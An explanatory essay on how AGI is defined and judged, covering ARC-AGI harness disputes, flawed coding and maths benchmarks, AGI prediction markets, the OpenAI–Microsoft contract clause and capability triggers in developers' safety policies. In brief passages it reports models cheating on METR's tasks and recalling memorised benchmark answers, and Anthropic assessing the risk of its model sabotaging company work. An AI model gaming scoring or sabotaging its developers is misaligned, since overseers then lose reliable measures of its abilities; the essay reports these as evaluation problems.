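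OpenAI released o3 in April 2025 and confirmed to ARC Prize that this was not the version ARC Prize had tested. The released model scored 53% on the semi-private set at its medium setting. A bettor who wanted a system that people could use would have had reason to wait for the release.

### The prize changes

In December 2024 ARC Prize promised to continue the competition until someone produced an efficient, open-source system that scored 85%. For 2025 it replaced the original puzzles with a harder version, ARC-AGI-2. The creator of Manifold's *Will the ARC-AGI grand prize be claimed by end of 2025?* had tried to guard against rule changes by promising to keep the threshold at 85%. He specified the private set but not the version of the benchmark. One trader thought the switch would be unfair to people who had worked on solutions, unless the fine print had warned them.

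By contrast, Good Judgment Open's *What will be the level of accuracy achieved* (2025) named ARC-AGI-2 and the leaderboard column that would settle the question. It also specified what would happen if the organisers disqualified a model or postponed the deadline. The winner scored 24.0% at about 20 cents per puzzle, and the question resolved to the 20–30% range. It drew only 17 forecasters, far fewer than a question about AGI would have, but the outcome was hard to dispute.

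In 2026 the meaning of "Grand Prize" changed too. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* awards it to the best written account of a solution, which judges score on six criteria. A separate $150,000 bonus goes to the first eligible system to reach 85% on the private set. But the background text of Manifold's *Will the ARC AGI Grand Prize be claimed before January 2027?* still describes a $1 million Grand Prize for reaching 85%, and the question resolves "yes" if ARC Prize awards any part of that prize. Traders gave "yes" a 45% chance. If ARC Prize pays for the best write-up, "yes" bettors could claim to have won even if no entry comes near 85%, and "no" bettors could reply that this is a different prize.

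Leading commercial models have passed the old threshold on both versions. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement, lists the model's scores as 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.0% on ARC-AGI-2. The scores are OpenAI's own, and they don't count toward the prize because Astra is closed.

### One model with two scores

In the third version, ARC-AGI-3, the player has to discover each game's controls, rules and goal. The score depends partly on how many actions the system takes compared with the median for people who completed the same level.

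On 3 September 2026 ARC Prize tested Astra with two harnesses. A harness is the software that gives a model its tools and memory. With the Standard harness, the model chooses which notes to carry forward as it plays. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses the conversation when it gets too long. ARC Prize ran the semi-private games with each harness at six settings for how much the model reasons. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results.

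| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With a threshold of 85%, Astra would have failed at every setting on the Standard harness and passed at every setting on the Provider Adapter harness. A cost limit of $20,000 would have excluded all six Standard runs, the cheapest of which cost $26,098, but only two of the Provider Adapter runs. With a threshold of 50%, a bet that specified the Standard harness would also have needed a rule for which settings counted, because Astra passed at only some of them.

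Manifold's *When will the first model reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3?* accepts only scores on ARC Prize's verified leaderboard. After the market opened, ARC Prize made its scoring rules more generous. The market's creator decided to follow the new rules because the data needed to apply the old ones weren't public.

OpenAI had complained about the harness in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The company explained that the official software deleted the model's private reasoning after every action and removed the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, so the model kept having to work out the game again. When OpenAI changed both settings, its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games.

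OpenAI's argument is reasonable, since its products use these settings and a human player doesn't forget her reasoning after each move. ARC Prize argues that every model should face the same minimal conditions, and that a future AGI should be able to solve the games by deciding for itself what to write down. A bettor who cares about what customers can do with a model might choose the Provider Adapter, while one who wants to compare models from different companies should choose the Standard harness.

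Allowing any harness would change the bet again. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Claude Opus 5 scores 30.2% under standard conditions but cleared every level with a harness built by Nvidia. The date of the milestone would then depend partly on when someone first built good enough software around an existing model.

### Why ARC Prize did not call it AGI

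In its announcement, OpenAI says that Astra "saturates" ARC-AGI-3, and lists its score of 99.9% beside 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI discloses in a footnote that Astra ran with OpenAI's harness. TNW pointed out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on that harness. TNW admitted that its launch coverage had repeated the mismatched comparison. According to TNW, OpenAI used the 99.9% score to declare that the AGI era had begun.

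ARC Prize called Astra a major advance but said it was "not claiming that it is AGI". When ARC Prize launched the benchmark, it had warned that a near-perfect score would not be proof of AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, so they leave out much of what makes the real world difficult. This objection applies equally to the 99.9% and 62.7% scores, and changing the harness would not resolve it.

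Astra, at its maximum setting with the Provider Adapter, still used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. "Human level" is ambiguous here. ARC Prize says people can solve all the games, but OpenAI estimates from the gameplay logs that the average tester would score 48%, because the score penalises extra actions.

Chollet had suggested in the 2024 post on o3 that people would know AGI had arrived when "creating tasks that are easy for regular humans but hard for AI" became impossible. This test avoids a fixed threshold, but it can't settle a bet, because failing to find such a task doesn't prove that none exists. It may also be getting harder to apply. ARC Prize is considering subjects for its next benchmark that include open-ended innovation and self-improving AI, and regular humans don't find either easy.

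### When the test is wrong

In the examples so far, the puzzles have been sound and only the test conditions have varied. Other benchmarks contain errors, which can make a score wrong even if everyone agrees on how to run the test.

SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from real open-source software. A model is given the existing code and a description of a fault, and it passes if its repair satisfies a set of hidden tests. OpenAI published this version in 2024, after experts had reviewed every problem. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, February 2026) reports an audit of the 138 problems that o3 couldn't solve consistently. The audit found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of them, or about 82. Most often, the hidden tests required a detail that the description left out, such as a particular function name, and rejected repairs that worked.

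If nobody can solve those 82 problems and the other 418 are sound, a perfect programmer would score 83.6%. The best model at the time scored 80.9%. Only a model that knew the missing details could have reached 90%, although a bet on that score would have seemed to be about whether AI could get somewhat better at programming. Some models did know them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one case its reasoning referred to a later release of the software. OpenAI also got every leading model it probed to reproduce parts of the published problems or solutions.

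Removing the flawed problems could reverse the outcome of the bet. A score of 80.9% means the model solved about 404 problems. If all of those were among the 418 sound problems, the corrected score would be 97%, well over the threshold. If 31 of them were flawed problems that the model had solved from memory, the corrected score would be 89%, just under the threshold.

OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. Scores on the public part of SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI then audited that test too. If a rule replaces a flawed benchmark with its recommended successor, the successor may also turn out to be flawed.

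FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, needed an even broader correction. In *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (June 2026), Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, reported addressing errors in 42% of the problems. If every error had caused a correct answer to be marked wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored 58% before the correction. The hardest tier also shrank from 50 problems to 43. Suppose a model had solved 26 of the original 50, or 52%. Removing seven problems, with no other changes, would put its new score between 44% and 60%, depending on how many of the seven it had solved. The correction could therefore drop the model below 50% after someone had already won a bet that it would reach that score.

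Reported scores can change for less obvious reasons. According to TNW, Fortune compared saved copies of OpenAI's Astra announcement and found that the FrontierMath score for a competitor, Claude Fable 5.1, had changed from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. Anyone using that page to settle a bet with an 80% threshold would have needed to specify which copy counted.

METR, a research group that tests what AI systems can do on their own, reports a "time horizon" for each model. This is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's June 2026 post on GPT-5.6 Sol gave 11.3 hours, 71 hours, or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. METR did not regard these figures as robust. The second and third figures would meet a threshold of 24 hours, but only the third would meet a threshold of 100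 hours. The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, a difference that would equal about a year and a half of progress if time horizons doubled every four months.

The three figures differ depending on what counts as success. A model that satisfies the scoring program without doing the task has shown some ability, but usually not the one the bettors had in mind. The bettors have to agree on whether such a result counts before the results come in, because afterwards each side will know which rule favors it.

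### Fixing the terms in advance

A criterion for ARC-AGI-3 could avoid most of these disputes with wording like this:

| Item | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Version | The games and scoring rules in force on the day the bet begins |
| Data split | The semi-private set |
| Harness | ARC Prize's Standard harness, with no additional tools |
| Cost limit | $30,000 for the whole set, at the developer's public prices on the day of the test |
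| Attempts | One official run at each reasoning setting, and the best one counts |
| Who runs it | ARC Prize, or a tester both sides accept if ARC Prize stops |
| Errors | Rescore the same answers if the tester publishes a correction within a year |

Under these terms, Astra's score of 62.7% would meet a bet's threshold of 60% but not one of 85%. A bettor who thinks the Standard harness is unfair can negotiate a different one, but only before the test.

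The rule on attempts needs care because a system can generate many answers and submit only one or two. ARC-AGI-1 limits how many answers a system can submit, but o3 generated up to 1,024 samples per puzzle. Bettors who also want to limit the search have to cap the number of samples or the amount of computation.

The rule on errors is harder to get right. If a bet follows every later correction, the result better reflects what the benchmark was supposed to measure, but it may never be final. Ignoring corrections settles the bet quickly but may reward a model for matching a wrong answer. A time limit on corrections is a compromise, though it can miss flaws that surface late. OpenAI published its audit of SWE-bench Verified 18 months after releasing the benchmark, so a one-year limit would have left the earliest scores uncorrected.

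## Criteria that rest on an announcement, a profit figure or a panel

Detailed terms like these take work to agree on, and someone still has to pay for the test. Some bettors and companies instead rely on something easier to observe, such as an announcement, a profit figure or a panel's vote. They don't have to choose a benchmark or a harness, but they let whoever makes the announcement, earns the profit or casts the votes decide what "AGI" means.

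### What counts as an announcement

Kalshi and Polymarket both take real-money bets on whether OpenAI will announce AGI. According to *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, a listing by the cryptocurrency wallet Solflare, the Kalshi market resolves to yes if OpenAI announces by the end of 2029 that it has attained AGI. OpenAI is the only source used to resolve the market. A second Kalshi market, listed in Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?*, covers every company and is stricter about language.

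Polymarket has run its question more than once. Struct's *openai announces it has achieved agi in 2025* records the edition for that year, in which about 1,000 traders put $358,000 through the market and the last trades priced "yes" at a tenth of a cent. The edition that runs to the end of 2026 has the same rule. For contrast, the table adds a play-money Manifold market, *Will OpenAI claim that it has achieved AGI in 2025?*

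| Market | Whose statement counts | What the statement must be |
|---|---|---|
| Kalshi, OpenAI | OpenAI | An announcement that it has attained AGI |
| Kalshi, any company | Any public or private company | An official, explicit statement that the company has achieved, attained, reached or developed AGI; "AGI-like" or "near-AGI" is not enough |
| Polymarket | OpenAI or its official representative | An announcement that it has created AGI |
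| Manifold | OpenAI or a top executive, such as Sam Altman or Greg Brockman | A claim to have achieved AGI |

Solflare's undated listing shows Kalshi traders giving OpenAI a 15% chance of announcing AGI before 2027 and a 44% chance before 2030. Polymarket's price for an OpenAI announcement before 2027 was 12% in early June, according to ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* The price in the any-company market was 71% for an announcement before 2030. If both 2030 prices held at the same time, traders saw a 27% chance that another company would announce AGI by then and OpenAI would not.

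### The AGI claims of September 2026

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its scores included 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 using OpenAI's preferred harness. At the press briefing, OpenAI's president, Brockman, said people might later date the creation of AGI to about that time, and perhaps to that model. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra As AI Race Intensifies* quotes him as adding, "For me personally, I do think we're there". He closed the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* (2026), a critical commentary on the launch.

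Brockman's remarks would very likely have met Manifold's rule, which named him, but that market had covered only 2025. The remarks probably fail Kalshi's any-company rule, because "we're there" does not explicitly state that OpenAI has developed AGI. The result under Polymarket's rule is the least certain. A "yes" bettor could argue that a company's president represents it officially at its own launch, but a "no" bettor could reply that Brockman was careful to speak for himself and left the date to be decided in hindsight.

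Three days later, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived", as The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reported. This was the most explicit claim of that week, but it didn't count in any of these markets, because Huang was crediting Astra, not claiming that Nvidia had achieved AGI, and he doesn't represent OpenAI.

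The Polymarket question was evidently still open on 7 September, when Benzinga's *Jensen Huang Saya AGI Has Arrived* (2026) gave the odds on what OpenAI would announce before 2027. There is no sign that Kalshi paid out on Brockman's remarks either.

### How a market would rule on a doubtful announcement

On Kalshi, a staff member decides whether an event satisfies the rule. On Polymarket, an approved user proposes an outcome, which stands unless someone challenges it. A challenge can lead to a vote by token holders. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* explains that voters on the losing side forfeit tokens to the winners, so each voter tries to guess how the others will vote, and the obvious guess is usually the correct answer. Token holders also want people to trust the system, because otherwise the token loses value.

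This works less well if the correct answer depends on the meaning of a word. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, vowed not to wear a suit until the war was over, and Polymarket traders bet on whether he would wear one. He wore a smart jacket to the Pope's funeral. Most news organisations didn't call it a suit, and the vote was "no". He later wore a similar outfit at a NATO summit, and the BBC and the *New York Post* called it a suit.

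*When prediction markets fail*, a newsletter from the venture capital firm a16z crypto, reports that traders bet more than $200 million on the market, which first resolved to "yes", then flipped to "no" after token holders disputed the result. The token holders who voted were supposed to follow both their own precedent and the consensus of the press, which now conflicted. A menswear writer told *Wired* that the outfit was technically a suit but that most people wouldn't think of it as one.

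Polymarket's AGI question could easily go the same way, because it too accepts a "consensus of credible reporting" alongside official information. ClearMarket notes that the rule has no tie-break between these sources. Coverage of Brockman's remarks already differed. Live Science's headline, *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, attributed the claim to the company, while Asianet Newsable reported his view that Astra *could* mark the arrival of AGI. If editors gradually settle on Live Science's version, "yes" bettors will have a better case in December than in September, even though Brockman's remarks will not have changed.

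Kalshi relies on OpenAI alone, which avoids that conflict, but a single source can be wrong or late. President Trump signed the bill that ended the 2025 government shutdown on 12 November. One contract depended on the federal personnel office's website, which didn't show the change until the 13th. Traders who had correctly bet on the 12th lost.

a16z crypto's proposed remedy is to have a language model judge the outcome, with the model and its instructions fixed when the market opens. A model owns no tokens and can't take a bribe, and traders could study its habits before they bet. For a question about OpenAI, though, someone would have to choose whose model does the judging.

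### Announcing AGI without having it

An announcement market can resolve to yes even if nobody has built AGI and nobody has lied. The wording "any company (public or private)" appears to include a three-person start-up whose founder sincerely believes he has built AGI, even if nobody has checked his system. An established developer could also announce AGI based on a loose definition of the term.

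A criterion that rests on an announcement can just as easily miss AGI that exists, because a developer could keep it secret or call it something else. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told CNBC in August 2025 that AGI was "not a super useful term". A company that stops using the term may never announce that it has built AGI.

Whether a company announces AGI also depends on what it would gain. The claim may impress customers and investors, but it also invites regulators to ask about safeguards. On the day of Huang's post, OpenAI's chief scientist was calling for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns, which would have fit awkwardly with a triumphant announcement. Huang's interest was more obvious, because his post also promised 400,000 more graphics processors, which Nvidia sells.

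The bets are too small to influence OpenAI, but they might tempt an employee who has seen the script for a launch. In *When Will We Reach AGI*, Drew described companies scrambling to stop staff from using confidential information on prediction markets, where bets on the latest OpenAI model had reached nearly $10 million in a week.

Some economists would look at investors' behaviour instead. If people expected AI to make them much richer soon, they would have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, which should push up real interest rates (rates after inflation). Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, reported that financial markets had reacted little to Huang's claim. No single company can move real interest rates with a press release, but they reflect expected economic growth and also respond to government borrowing and central banks, so a bet on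 AGI couldn't rest on them alone.

### The word in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft

Far more money depended on the term "AGI" in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, its largest early investor. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". That is a sensible goal, but two companies could argue for years about whether it had been met. "Most" might mean most hours worked, most occupations or most of what employers pay for. The wording doesn't exclude physical work, so a system that runs only on computers might not qualify, however clever it is.

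What counts as valuable also changes as machines improve. If AI did 60% of today's paid work very cheaply, the price of that work would fall, and the 40% that still needed people could account for most spending. A company could then meet the definition as judged by the economy of 2018, even if it didn't meet it as judged by the economy at the time.

OpenAI's GDPval test, published in September 2025, comes close to the charter's wording because it grades AI on valuable tasks from 44 occupations. Tech Trenches points out that OpenAI left GDPval out of Astra's launch announcement and system card. The commentary also concedes that a high score wouldn't prove AGI, because the tasks are single assignments, while jobs last for months.

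Under the original arrangement with Microsoft, OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached AGI. Microsoft's licence covered only technology from before that point, so OpenAI stood to gain from the decision. According to a report in *The Information*, which Tech Trenches cites through TechCrunch, the companies added a financial test to the contract in 2023, tying AGI to systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profit.

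The reported profit test was based on what a system *could* generate, which is a forecast, and each company would have had an obvious reason to commission a different one. Actual profit would be easier to verify but would still be a poor proxy for general intelligence. Alphabet, Google's parent company, earned about $100 billion in 2024, mostly from advertising. A developer with AGI might earn much less if rivals had it too and competition drove prices down. The figure makes more sense as the point at which investors have had their return than as a definition of AGI.

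### Who wanted AGI early, and who wanted it late

On 28 October 2025 the companies announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Several rights depended on the outcome:

- OpenAI would share its revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft could use OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first.
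- Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and to offer its models to developers through the Azure cloud service, would last until AGI.

Microsoft's licence for models and products, by contrast, would now run through 2032 even if OpenAI reached AGI.

OpenAI paid Microsoft 20% of its revenue, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*, a news report on the deal's later revision. If annual revenue were $50 billion, declaring AGI one year sooner would have saved OpenAI $10 billion. Microsoft would have lost that sum, but its stake in OpenAI, about 27% in October 2025, would have reduced its net loss to roughly $7.3 billion. OpenAI had a strong reason to want AGI verified early, while Microsoft stood to gain from a delay. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had already told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that claiming an AGI milestone for oneself was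 "nonsensical benchmark hacking", and that he would look for 10% growth in the world economy instead.

The panel only partly removed OpenAI's control over the decision. It could act only after OpenAI had declared AGI, so it could reject a premature declaration but couldn't make OpenAI issue an overdue one. The companies didn't publish who would choose the panel's members or what standard the members would apply. A joint statement of 27 February 2026, quoted in Willison (2026), described the contract's definition of AGI and the process for applying it as unchanged. The contract therefore did contain a definition, but outsiders couldn't tell whether it was the charter's, the profit test or something else.

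Neutral experts would also have been hard to find, since many who know the most about advanced AI work for its developers or own shares in them. The companies could each have named one member and had those two choose a third, as Kapor and Kurzweil arranged for their committee, but the third member might then have decided a dispute worth billions.

Finance already has panels like this. When a company or country may have defaulted on its debt, committees of major market participants vote on whether credit default swaps, a kind of insurance against default, should pay out. A default is a fairly well-defined event, but critics still accuse the committees of opacity, conflicts of interest and inconsistent rulings, according to a16z crypto.

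The AGI panel never announced a ruling. On 27 April 2026, two months after calling the process unchanged, the companies revised the deal again. They published the same text in OpenAI's *NEXT PHASE OF MICROSOFT PARTNERSHIP* and on Microsoft's blog (Microsoft, 2026). Under the new terms, OpenAI keeps paying Microsoft the same percentage through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can sell its products through any cloud provider. Directions on Microsoft (2026), an analyst firm, concluded that the AGI clause was gone, and Willison read the wording the same way.

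OpenAI gave up the chance to end the payments early by declaring AGI, and Microsoft gave up the chance to collect without limit for as long as AGI had not arrived. The companies said the change brought "greater predictability". A calendar date and a sum of money are much easier to verify than AGI, and both companies evidently preferred them once the amounts had become large.

Brockman made his remarks 129 days later. According to Tech Trenches, when asked about AGI at the briefing, he said that it no longer triggered anything in a contract and that he saw it as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Under the old terms, Microsoft's lawyers would have scrutinized the statement "I do think we're there", and he might well not have made it. The timing doesn't prove that the amendment freed him to speak, because Astra was also a much stronger model than anything OpenAI had in April. Still,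 bets on an announcement depended on a contract negotiation as well as on progress in AI. One Manifold trader had argued in 2025 that the $100 billion condition made a claim unlikely for a few years, which was sound reasoning only while the condition lasted.

### A panel that may have to vote in 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute uses a panel to resolve its question, and no payment depends on the panel's decision. The question resolves to yes if most panelists agree, before 2100, that a commercially available system beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation while staying within the question's cost limit.

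When the institute surveyed its experts in spring 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. Assuming it does happen by then, the median date was 2050. People who quote 2050 as the experts' date for AGI usually drop that condition. If there is an 80% chance of a yes, and half of that falls before 2050, the overall chance by 2050 is only 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% later, at the date by which 62.5% of the yes outcomes have occurred. These figures are approximate because the two medians may come from different experts.

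The remaining 20% also covers the chances that machines never become that good, that they become good enough but cost too much, and that the panel fails to agree about a system that does qualify.

Panelists in 2050 may not apply the same standard that panelists would in 2026. The 2025 baseline for human performance fixes part of that standard. But few people in 2050 will clearly remember how good a 90th-percentile accountant was in 2025, and the accountants of 2050 will have worked with AI for their whole careers. Panelists would have to reconstruct the comparison from old records, if those records still exist.

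The panelists' idea of AGI may also drift, in either direction. People have often stopped regarding an ability as intelligent once a machine had it, which would make later panelists stricter. Companies that advertise an "AGI era" may make them more lenient, since panelists who have heard the term applied to ordinary products for 20 years might agree without checking every clause of the definition. More than a fifth of the AI researchers in the Cybernews poll already said that AGI exists, and presumably few of them had the institute's demanding definition in mind.

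Changes in the panel's membership could affect the date as much as changes in its members' opinions. If the panel has 100 members and the share who think AGI exists rises by five percentage points a year, replacing ten sceptics with ten believers would produce a majority two years earlier, with no change in the technology. The panelists also make forecasts on the same question, so someone who publicly predicted 2035 has a small reason to judge that AGI has arrived that year.

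Survey researchers can detect this kind of drift by describing the same few hypothetical cases to every respondent and comparing their ratings, which show how strict each person is. The institute could describe several imaginary AI systems now, some clearly below its definition and some just above it, and ask each future panel which of them are AGI. If the 2040 panel accepted a system that the 2026 panel had rejected, the institute would know that the standard had moved.

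### Cost, clarity and interested parties

| Criterion | Cost of settling it | Clarity | Exposure to interested parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement | Almost nothing | High if the company uses the exact words, poor otherwise | The company chooses the words and the date |
| Profit figure | Low for audited profits | High for past profits, low for what a system "could" earn | Each side can commission its own forecast |
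| Panel in a contract | Experts' fees and probably lawyers' | Depends on a definition that may be confidential | Billions of dollars depend on the vote |
| Panel in a forecast | Small each year, but for up to 75 years | Public definition, but hard to apply | Mostly reputations |

Only the two panels require anyone to consider whether the machine has the capability. A criterion based on an announcement or a profit figure takes less work to apply because nobody has to make that judgment.

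The forecasting panel looks the most trustworthy of the four, but that is partly because its vote has so few consequences. If a contract used the panel's verdict to trigger payments, the companies involved would have a reason to lobby the panelists, hire some of them and dispute how the institute chose the rest.

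## Capability triggers in company policies and law

AI developers and legislators already attach obligations to definitions of this kind. A policy trigger is a stated condition that, once met, obliges a company or government to act, for example by guarding a model against theft or delaying its release. Holden Karnofsky (2024) discusses such policies as if-then commitments, in which a developer promises that if a model has capability X, mitigations Y will be in place, and that it will delay deployment if necessary. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, had already adopted a policy of this kind in September 2023, in the spirit of a framework from METR.

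Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) points out that people can agree on what certain situations would require without agreeing on whether major risks are imminent. This is part of the appeal of if-then commitments, since someone who thinks dangerous AI is 30 years away gives up little by promising to take precautions when it arrives. By mid-2024, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published fairly detailed frameworks of this kind, and sixteen companies had said they would write similar ones.

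### How a trigger differs from a bet

Anyone could read the AI proofs from the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad, and Caplan published the answers he graded. When a model is unreleased, its developer runs most of the tests, sees the results first and usually decides whether they meet the condition, even though it has a stake in the outcome.

Metaculus can resolve a badly worded question as ambiguous, but a company with a finished model must either release it or hold it back. If the company declines to rule on whether the model has met a capability trigger, it is still making a decision, usually to release the model.

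The two possible errors also differ in how much harm they do. Suppose a false alarm does harm F, a missed capability does harm L, and the probability that the model has the capability is p. Taking precautions does less harm on average if pL > (1 − p)F, which means p > F/(F + L). If missing the capability would be nine times as harmful as a false alarm, the company should act once p exceeds 10%. The adjudicator of an even-odds bet has no reason to prefer either error and would wait until "yes" was more likely than "no". False alarms still do some harm, though. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that the safeguards on its Astra model might stop legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

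Finally, a trigger gives the developer a reason not to measure. If a certain test result would force it to delay a product, it may prefer a weak test, or none. Kurzweil, by contrast, wants somebody to run a test because he can't win his bet without one. Tests can also be weak without this motive. When Anthropic reviewed the first year of its policy, it found that some evaluations had left out basic ways of getting the best performance from a model, such as taking the best of several attempts. It thought the risk of having seriously underestimated its models was low. But METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol varied at least 24-fold depending on the scoring rule, which suggests that a tester's choices can matter a lot.

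### Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research

The Anthropic trigger closest to AGI concerns AI that can do AI research. Anthropic worries that such AI could speed up AI progress so much that other dangerous capabilities would arrive faster than anyone could prepare for them. It added a threshold for this in October 2024 and has reworded it several times since.

| Version | In force from | What meets the threshold |
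|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Lower level: AI can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. Higher level: one year brings two years' worth of average 2018–2024 progress |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | A model could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | AI could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or progress is twice as fast as it would be without AI's help |
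| 3.4 | July 2026 | The same, but progress must also be twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.1, includes a calculation for its higher level. Anthropic estimated that the computing used to train leading models had grown 4.2-fold a year, that better algorithms added a factor of 2.8, and that improvements after training added a factor of 3. The product is about 35-fold a year. Fitting two years of such progress into one would mean a 35², or 1,225-fold, increase in that year, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000-fold.

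The threshold is less precise than it looks because the last of the three factors was an informal estimate, where a bettor would have insisted on a published index. If that factor were 2, the threshold would be about 550-fold, and if it were 4, about 2,200-fold.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) left out the arithmetic behind "two years of progress in one." Readers took the phrase to mean either that AI capabilities improve twice as fast or that researchers are twice as productive. The second threshold is much easier to reach, because researchers also need computers and time for experiments, so doubling their productivity doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress. In version 3.1, Anthropic specified the first meaning, with the example that if progress is normally 9-fold a year, doubling the rate means 81-fold progress in a year.

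The July change addressed the case where AI only keeps progress from slowing. Suppose the best sustained rate in the past was 9-fold a year, and progress would now have slowed to 3-fold without AI, but AI keeps it at 9-fold. Progress is then twice as fast as it would be without AI, since two years of 3-fold growth make 9-fold. That would satisfy the comparison in version 3.1 but not the one in version 3.4, because progress is no faster than before. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the July version, explains that a steady trend may simply continue, whereas the threshold is meant to catch the start of a runaway acceleration. Anthropic acknowledges in the changelog that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

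Even the clairvoyant from the forecasters' wording test would have trouble judging Anthropic's criterion, because it depends partly on how fast AI would have progressed without AI's help. The comparison with past rates is easier because those rates actually occurred, although Anthropic doesn't say how to measure "aggregate capabilities". The threshold can also be met by a doubling that Anthropic only expects. This is sensible for a safety rule, since waiting a year to confirm the acceleration would defeat the rule's purpose, but it means that judging whether the threshold has been met partly requires a forecast.

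### A ruling after the tests ran out

Under version 2.1, Anthropic had to treat a model as having passed a threshold unless it could show that the model was sufficiently far below it. In February 2026, under nearly the same text, Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher.

By then, the model had saturated most of the automated tests for this threshold. According to its system card, the technical report that accompanies a release, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. None thought the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better supporting software. The employees used the model in their own work, so they were well placed to notice what it couldn't do. But they also worked for the company that wanted to release it, and 16 people is a small sample for such a decision.

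Anthropic determined that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but acknowledged that this was getting harder to rule out confidently and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage the company's work, as it had promised for any model clearly stronger than Opus 4.5.

Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to make the case, in a similar document, that it had identified and reduced the risks from models with bad goals. It would also have required a level of security that Anthropic already had. Anthropic could therefore do most of what the trigger required without ruling that a model had met it. This is a good way to handle doubt when the obligation is to write a report, but it would have been much harder at the next level, which required security against theft by governments.

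Version 3.0 took effect two weeks later and dropped the entry-level researcher from the threshold. Anthropic had already described the main danger at that level as sabotage by its own AI, and version 3.0 has a separate threshold for AI systems in a position to commit sabotage, which may explain the change. A model may reach the sabotage threshold before it can replace an entry-level researcher, so this part of the policy is arguably stricter. A less charitable explanation could also be that Anthropic removed a test it was about to fail.

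Anthropic has changed what it commits to do when a model crosses a capability threshold. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) committed it not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had adequate safeguards. Since version 3.0, the policy has separated what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused, the least careful ones would set the pace. At the automated-research threshold, Anthropic commits to pursue the relevant goals in its published safety roadmap, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic describes these as public goals rather than "hard commitments".

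Two firmer obligations remain. Anthropic must get an outside review if its risk report covers a model above the threshold and the public version leaves out important information. It must also delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but this applies only in two cases. The first is when Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The second is when every competitor that has or will soon have one can make such an argument too. Anthropic has therefore changed what happens when a model crosses the threshold, as well as how the threshold is defined. The earlier promise was also conditional, since a footnote in version 2.1 allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent protection.

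Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, rule on the risk assessments. They also propose changes to the policy's wording, which the board approves after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the company's management. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely on the grounds that other developers' models pose similar risks, the board and the trust must both approve the report.

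### OpenAI's Critical level for cyberattacks

OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. A model reaches the framework's Critical level for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention
- it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal

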